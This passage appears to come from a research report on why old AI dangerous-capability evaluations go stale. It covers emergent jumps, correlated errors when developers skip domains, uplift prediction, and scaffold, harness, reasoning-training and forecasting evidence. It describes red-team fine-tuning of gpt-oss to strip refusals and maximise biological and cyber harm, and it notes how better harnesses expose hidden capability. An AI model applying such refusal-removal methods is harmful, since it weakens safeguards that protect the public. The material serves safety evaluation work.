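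Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six of their tasks, the models' underlying predictions were improving while the scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, since jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose between categories. They also couldn't use the improvement in the underlying predictions to predict when the score would rise.

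Critics have since questioned whether the smoother measures capture the ability that matters. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right answer to a sum is 9724, a model that writes 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7000.

Others have found sudden changes that still appear under smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 data sets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain value, then rose. The researchers found a similar turning point when they scored the exam questions with measures that give credit for partial confidence.

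This result suggests that finer scoring will not always give early warning. It also suggests that developers could watch the text-prediction error instead, but they would know the critical value only after some model had passed it. The climb was gradual once it began, so the finding is stronger evidence that improvement can start unexpectedly than that it can happen suddenly.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, using the same data and settings but different random starting points. At certain sizes, some models had learned the general method and the rest had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

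The researchers found the same split when they reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times with different random starts. The split remained when they used a continuous measure. If large models behave this way too, an old score may partly reflect an unlucky random start, and a successor trained by the same method could do much better. Nobody knows whether they do, because training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much.

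Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, provide the broadest evidence for gradual change. They analysed two sets of public test results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is good evidence that progress is gradual across the whole population of models, but weaker evidence about a developer's next model. If different model families jump at different sizes, combining their results will smooth the jumps away.

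*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. In their example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This improvement came from elicitation, which the expiry formula accounts for with *e*. An old test without that prompt would therefore have understated what the model could do.

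### Why the jump matters even if the skill rose smoothly

An attacker who completes 30 of the 32 steps needed to steal a file does not have the file. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore misrepresent how a skill grows while fairly showing how the danger grows. Hu and colleagues similarly object to changing the measure because a smoother score gives little information about the exact result people care about.

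Costs change in the same way. Suppose each attempt at the 32-step task costs an attacker $100. At 90% success per step, one completed attack costs about $2,900 on average. At 98%, it costs about $190, which many more people can afford. Even if a failed attempt alerts the victim and rules out a second try, the attacker's chance of success rises from 3% to 52%.

It also makes little practical difference whether a sudden gain counts as "emergent", because a developer who skipped the test would miss it either way. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word for cases where a system reorganises itself internally in a way that allows a simpler description of its behaviour. They note that a program may start working only when its last part is in place, and that such a sudden gain is not enough to make the ability emergent.

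If the smooth-progress view is right, developers can often see a danger coming, but only if they measure the underlying skill. Evaluators can use the number of steps a model completes to estimate when it will approach the threshold, and whole-task success to judge whether it has reached it. In a skipped domain they have neither measurement, so a smooth rise will surprise them as much as a sudden one.

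### Skipping several domains at once

Even if each decision to skip a domain looks safe by itself, the decisions together may not be. Suppose a developer skips five domains and has a 10% chance of being wrong about each. If the errors are independent, the chance of being wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, since better general reasoning or tool use could help a model in several domains at once. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the new model has made a large general advance. If it has, each skip judgment has a 40% chance of being wrong, and if it hasn't, each has a 2.5% chance. The overall chance of error in each domain is still 10%, and the developer should still expect half an error on average across the five, but the errors now tend to occur together.

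| | Independent errors | Shared rise in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one error | 41% | 28% |
| Three or more errors | 0.9% | 6.4% |

The shared rise makes a record with no errors more likely, but it also makes several errors in the same release about seven times as likely. Errors that coincide could be worse than the same number spread over several releases, because the developer would have to build safeguards for several domains at once.

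It also means that testing one domain gives information about the others. If the developer in this example tests one of the five and finds that the old judgment was wrong, the chance of a general advance rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of error in each remaining domain rises from 10% to about 33%. If the old judgment was right, the chance of error in each remaining domain falls only slightly, to 7.5%. Finding one error is therefore a good reason to bring forward the expiry dates in all the domains, but the drop to 7.5% is too small to justify extending them.

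These figures assume that developers got the average right. If a general advance is more likely than they think, the 10% is too low. At 30% per domain, five independent judgments would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error.

How closely real abilities move together is uncertain. In Sun and Wang's analysis, broad tests of reasoning and knowledge were the most strongly connected to other abilities, while mathematics and truthfulness were more independent and sometimes moved in the opposite direction to general reasoning. A developer can therefore use general scores as a warning of a shared rise in abilities, but cannot rely on them to detect a gain in a single specialised skill.

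### Predicting uplift from older trials

Results from uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without a model, are the hardest to keep current. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these trials can take months, while new models appear far more often. They propose predicting a new model's result from older trials, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a preset threshold.

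Uplift here is the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it, so a ratio of 2 means that the model doubles their performance. Researchers would take the models that already have trial results and fit an equation relating this ratio to the models' scores on cheap automated benchmarks. To estimate the uplift from a minor new version, a developer would enter its benchmark scores into the equation. The developer would run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is above the chosen level.

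Each domain would have its own equation, because the scores that predict biological uplift may not predict hacking uplift. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with a measure of how reliably the model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they suggest general coding tests and exercises in breaking into systems. Separate equations would avoid the averaging problem in Anthropic's old effective-compute measure.

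The proposal resembles an expiry date, but it depends on what the new model can do instead of how much time has passed. A sudden gain would trigger a trial immediately if it showed up in the benchmarks. Benchmarks are still tests, so a developer would have to run at least those in every domain.

So far the equation is only a proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted one, and the trials they list would be a poor basis for it. Several had only eight to ten people in each group or did not report how many took part, and the published ratios all concern biology. Results can also differ for a single model. In tests of how well people could draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, while a later report gave 1.5 for the same model. If the level for a new trial were 2, only one of these results would trigger it.

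The equation's form is also a problem, because it makes predicted uplift rise in a straight line with each benchmark score. Suppose the benchmark measures success per step and the dangerous task has 32 steps. A researcher who had seen only models at 90% and 95% per step, which complete the whole task 3% and 19% of the time, would draw a line through those points and predict 29% for a model at 98%. The true figure is 52%. Old trials of weak models would lead to predictions that are too low just as the danger begins to grow quickly. A curved equation might fit better, but choosing the right curve would require trials of models close to the threshold.

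Developers could partly compensate by setting a low threshold for running new trials. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also object to treating a statistically non-significant result as evidence of safety. A developer who wants to claim that uplift is low should have to show that it falls within a limit chosen beforehand. Small trials with wide margins of error usually can't show this.

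## Experiments on what tools, scaffolds and further training add to a model

The expiry date of an old result depends on how much room the developer leaves for a sudden jump (*j*) and for weak elicitation (*e*). Researchers can estimate both by experiment if they change one thing at a time. They can give the same model a better scaffold, or train one base model (a model that has only been pretrained) further. In the experiments below, the gains range from nothing measurable to more than 50 percentage points.

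### METR's test of GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried both kinds of change on GPT-4. The model is long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. METR ran AI agents on 195 tasks in 12 families, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard science questions with access to the web. It chose tasks it guessed would suit the agents of the time, and used none of them to develop the agents.

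METR first tested two versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

METR then held the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

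METR gave reasons these gains might be too high. It had kept some task families only after checking that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one of their tasks, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of similar ability. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% was probably too low.

The measured gains might be too low for other reasons. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without full access to the model, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. It also noted that developers may have done less to improve the skills that matter for dangerous tasks, which could leave more room for easy gains in those skills.

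A developer that tests a model partway through training should therefore be careful with a low score. METR recommended fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it. METR thought large further gains were harder to find once a developer had done this competently, though it called its results inconclusive.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 25 points on METR's tasks is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a mathematics benchmark. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from a given technique.

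To calculate it, researchers take a model trained with compute *C* and record its score. They add the technique, which might be a tool, a prompt or a scaffold, and record the higher score. They then estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher score:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results seldom allowed an exact estimate of *C*′, so they often looked for a small model with the technique that beat a much larger one without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's gives a minimum for the gain.

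Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though the model had a translation tool.

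LATS, another scaffold, searches through many possible solutions and uses feedback from failed attempts. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a coding benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which would make the gain from LATS equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

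Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. Anthropic's policy at the time relied on a safety buffer of six times effective compute, so a single technique equivalent to a 20-fold increase could have used up the buffer in the domains where it worked. The comparison is rough because extra training compute improves a model generally, while most of these techniques help only with certain tasks.

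The techniques were also cheap. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000, which many outsiders could afford.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and they found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models. They also noticed that a technique often works only once a model is large enough, so a developer whose last model gained nothing from a scaffold can't assume the same of the next one. The measure also fails for entirely new abilities. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and had it carry out chemical syntheses. A model without the equipment could not do this at all, so there is no *C*′ to estimate.

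### Reasoning training on the same base model

Neither of these studies covered reasoning training on the scale that developers later used. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, provides an unusually clean before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a program checked each final answer or ran the code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

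The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches.

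This 55-point gain is larger than the 49-point rise in the invented hacking example. It slightly overstates the gain a developer would see between two finished products, because the first score came from a base model. As with GPT-4, ordinary post-training would probably have raised that score somewhat.

DeepSeek's researchers concluded that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which the right training can unlock. In that sense, the 15.6% score understated the base model's ability. But evaluators would have needed a large training programme to discover this, not just a better prompt or a few more attempts. A developer relying on the old score would therefore do better to treat the difference as a new gain (*c*) than as a fault in the test (*u*).

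The gain also came quickly. DeepSeek released V3, a chat model built on the same base, in December 2024 and published its reasoning models the following month. An evaluator following a rule to retest every three or six months could easily have missed the change.

Reasoning training improved some skills more than others. R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek built from the same base, was only slightly better than V3 at software engineering. The researchers explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because its tests take a long time to run. They expected the method to work best on tasks where a program can reliably check the answer.

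This suggests which decisions to skip a domain are most likely to go out of date. A program can check whether a model has broken into a practice computer, but it can't easily check whether a novice could grow a virus in a real laboratory by following the model's advice. Reasoning training may therefore make an old cyber result unreliable sooner than an old result about laboratory skill, although a program can also mark many written biology questions. The mathematics scores can't settle this because they don't measure dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek acknowledged that better reasoning could make harmful plans more workable if someone got past R1's safeguards.

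### Scaffolds in 2026

Scaffolds have become much more elaborate since METR's first study. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses public leaderboard data to compare 18 models from four developers, many of the models under more than one scaffold. Most of its comparisons are between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for a particular benchmark. The leaderboard records accuracy and the cost of running the model.

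In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold, which would reduce the computing cost of an attack from $10,000 to $100. The researchers estimated that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so the best change of scaffold was worth roughly two years of progress. Costs matter for old test results because evaluators normally stop after a fixed budget, and a model that reached the limit under one scaffold might have finished under another.

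On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the same specialised scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, and others less accurate, more expensive or both. But on a benchmark of scientific tasks, a specialised scaffold helped every model.

These differences often changed the models' rankings. If one model beat another on GAIA under the first scaffold, it had only about a 58% chance of doing so under the second. This is a problem for rules that compare a new model with an old one, such as the European "similarly safe or safer" clause. The new model may score no higher than the old one merely because the scaffold suits the old one better.

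Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and had Claude, Anthropic's model, run and review the data analysis under their guidance. Almost all their comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look better. The specialised scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their benchmarks to do as well on other tasks. The data do not show whether scaffolds have improved over time or which of their parts produce the gains.

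METR got a much less dramatic result in February 2026. It mostly measures time horizons with two of its own scaffolds, and sceptics had suggested that commercial coding scaffolds would do much better. To test this, a METR researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with earlier runs in METR's scaffolds.

Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. When the researcher recalculated the comparison on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) barely changed its time horizon.

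METR's result is also limited because its tasks give the model no human help, whereas programmers usually supervise Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI also has a version of GPT-5 made specially for Codex, which might have done better, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would add 1 to *e* in the expiry formula, or 4.7 months at the faster of the two rates for cyber tasks.

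The two sets of findings are compatible. METR compared reasonably good scaffolds by how long a task the models could complete, while the 100-fold difference was in cost at equal accuracy. Even in METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with one of the in-house scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other. A developer who has tried several competent scaffolds can be fairly confident that another will not greatly change the result, at least on similar tasks, but trying only one generic scaffold gives much less reason for confidence.

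### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Memory settings that sound minor can matter more than elaborate tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on one harness and 99.9% on another.

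ARC Prize's Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At the "low" setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

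OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports OpenAI's main point.

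OpenAI already used both settings in its products. An evaluator who relied on the official harness would therefore have greatly underestimated the system customers were using, which makes *u* large in this case.

The harness accounts for only part of Astra's improvement. On the same Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37 points, bringing it to 99.9%. A widely shared comparison set that 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

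These results do not show that better memory would improve every model or every task this much. The games are long and depend on remembering earlier events, and lost reasoning does the most harm in tasks like that. They also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world tasks. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need, so 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and it does not claim that the 99.9% makes Astra a general intelligence.

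Evaluators running a dangerous-capability test need to know what an attacker could get out of a model under good conditions, so a fair comparison between models is the wrong goal.

### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI ran a more direct test before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as they could in biology and cyberattacks. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

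The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions to answer and faulty laboratory protocols to correct. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text.

The biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

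The training made little difference to the model's cyberattack skills. Its scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The researchers also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where it had to link many steps together. It completed none of them without hints, and OpenAI's stronger model o3 completed none either.

Wallace and colleagues attributed the difference to two things: the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. They traced most failures to weak general skills, such as time management and persistence, in which gpt-oss had already had extensive training. Other methods, including having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

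OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group judged the fine-tuned model to be below the High threshold in both domains. Part of the case was that the model scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. An error in that older judgment would therefore have weakened the case for gpt-oss.

This is good evidence that a modest amount of extra training does not always overturn a "far below" result. The result is still a lower bound on what attackers could do. The researchers acknowledged that their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have helped. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code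 for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live system.

The researchers did not fine-tune a version of the model for AI self-improvement, the third domain in OpenAI's framework. They wrote that the model "is not close to high capability" there and that additional fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. The cyber result gives this judgment some support, because fine-tuning had not fixed the model's general weaknesses as an agent. But the researchers based the judgment on what they already believed about the model and did not test it.

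### Which changes put an old result most at risk

The table shows whether each gain would have made an old result stale or exposed a weakness in the original test.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Problem with the old result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | Stale |
| METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 | 30% | 38% (not significant) | None clearly shown |
| Reasoning training of R1-Zero | 15.6% | 71.0% | Stale |
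| Better memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Under-measured |
| Better memory settings for GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Under-measured |
| Harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss for cyberattack | Low | No clear change | None clearly shown |

The scores come from different benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable, but a major new round of post-training looks like the greatest threat to an old result's validity, especially if it introduces a kind of training new to the model. It can produce a very large gain within weeks, and even the most careful earlier test would not have revealed the new ability. A developer should stop relying on its earlier decisions to skip domains when such training starts, at least in domains where a program can check success.

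A poor harness can hide almost as much capability, but evaluators can largely prevent this by testing with the product's settings and trying several good scaffolds. Small additions to a well-trained model in a competent scaffold seem to matter least, though later checkpoints and larger token budgets both raised scores in cyber tests in 2026.

Few of these experiments measured dangerous capability. Only two of METR's 195 tasks in 2024 were hacking exercises, and both were rated very easy. The R1-Zero result concerns school mathematics, and the Astra result concerns puzzle games. Even the gpt-oss study mostly used harmless tasks that stand in for steps in an attack.

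Dangerous skills could respond more strongly or more weakly than these substitutes. METR suspected that dangerous skills had more room for easy gains because developers had not been trying to improve them. The gpt-oss cyber result suggests a weaker response, since general weaknesses held the model back and specialised training did not remove them. If that pattern is common, old cyber results may stay accurate after specialised fine-tuning but become outdated when a developer improves its models' general ability to carry out long tasks.

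## How well experts forecast dangerous capabilities

Experiments can measure how much a model gains from new training or better tools, but we need forecasts to tell whether anyone expected the gain. A forecaster looks at what earlier models could do and commits to a number or probability, which others can score once they know the outcome. Developers rarely leave such a record when they skip a domain.

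In the forecasts scored so far, experts usually underestimated how fast AI models' test scores would rise. But they greatly overestimated how useful the models would be in the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores through the company Hypermind. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the actual scores a year later were so high that the forecasters had considered them very unlikely. Steinhardt had also expected slower progress, and he registered new personal forecasts in July 2022.

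Those forecasts came due in June 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave the most realistic probabilities. Hypermind's superforecasters, who had forecast accurately on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. A few questions can't prove much, but Steinhardt's improvement suggests that people can correct a belief about the pace of progress after seeing it fail.

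The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

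Four of these concerned AI performance. AI systems did much better than most participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). In July 2025 they also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to these outcomes.

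| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A general improvement in reasoning would raise all four scores at once, so the four outcomes are not independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four errors are therefore closer to one large misjudgment about the speed of AI progress than to four separate mistakes.

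The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the misjudgment. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

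Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules over the 38 questions, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

A tester who copies "far below" from the last model's file is in effect using the no-change rule. That rule scored well in the tournament partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores were changing quickly, so the rule's success on other questions is no reason to use it for them. Extending the trend is a better default and takes a developer almost no effort.

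### The Virology Capabilities Test

A more specialised group made a larger error about virology. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two research organisations, created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can find and fix problems in complex laboratory work with viruses. This skill is valuable in medical research, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise.

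The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher standard than the average virologist. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% of them had a doctorate.

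*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert expected AI to match the top team some time after 2030. o3 had done so by April 2025, so the median forecast was off by more than five years.

Part of the error was probably that forecasters underestimated what models could already do. The researchers compared models with the human teams only after collecting the forecasts, so the forecasters did not know how close existing models were. Public models had overtaken expert virologists many months before the test's creators could confirm it. In the earlier formula, some of the gap may have been *u*, which better testing would have revealed at the time, rather than *c*, the progress made afterwards. Forecasters who underestimate the current model will tend to underestimate the next one too, even if they judge the rate of progress correctly.

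The same experts' median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. They wrongly thought such a model was years away.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest (2025), a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. It kept 421 responses and later scored them with help from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

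Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain any scores they underestimated.

The experts' median forecasts were very close on two of the five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 equals a human expert baseline, they forecast 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they forecast 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecast was somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark (forecast 88%, best result 80.9%), and too low on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use (forecast 60%, best result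 72.6%).

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because it fell between early forecasts that were too low and later ones that were too high. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. In December, while people were still answering, OpenAI announced o3 with a reported score of about 25%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that these early forecasts ended up about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high.

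The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was in a risk domain. The median forecast for the best model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might draw more scrutiny.

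Respondents had also started from an outdated figure. AI Digest told them that the best existing score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points over the year. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. A developer that relies on an old cyber result could make the same mistake.

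Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On Cybench, 70% of these ranges included the true score, so many people whose best guess was too low had allowed for a result as high as 82%. A developer deciding whether to skip a domain should therefore look at the upper end of a forecast. If it plans around an unbiased median, the model will be more capable than planned about half the time.

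The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from Medium to High, and Epoch AI counts this rise as having happened. AI Digest had expected to call the question ambiguous because OpenAI had since changed its categories. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI had removed that category.

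The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better:

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

Someone who answered 50% to all three questions about official risk levels would have scored 0.25. The median respondent did slightly worse than that, despite doing well on most benchmarks. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, and events given a 30% chance should happen nearly a third of the time. The questions also required people to predict a company's decisions, in addition to its models' capabilities.

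### A laboratory trial of novices

Forecasters made their largest known error in the other direction when they predicted what people could do with AI in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their biological safety filters turned off.

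Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

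Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rate in each group (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table also includes the rates the researchers assumed when they planned the trial.

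| Source of estimate | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 27% forecast was clearly too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed would have been about one in a million. The 12% forecast for the other group was less wrong. At that rate, five or fewer of the 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time.

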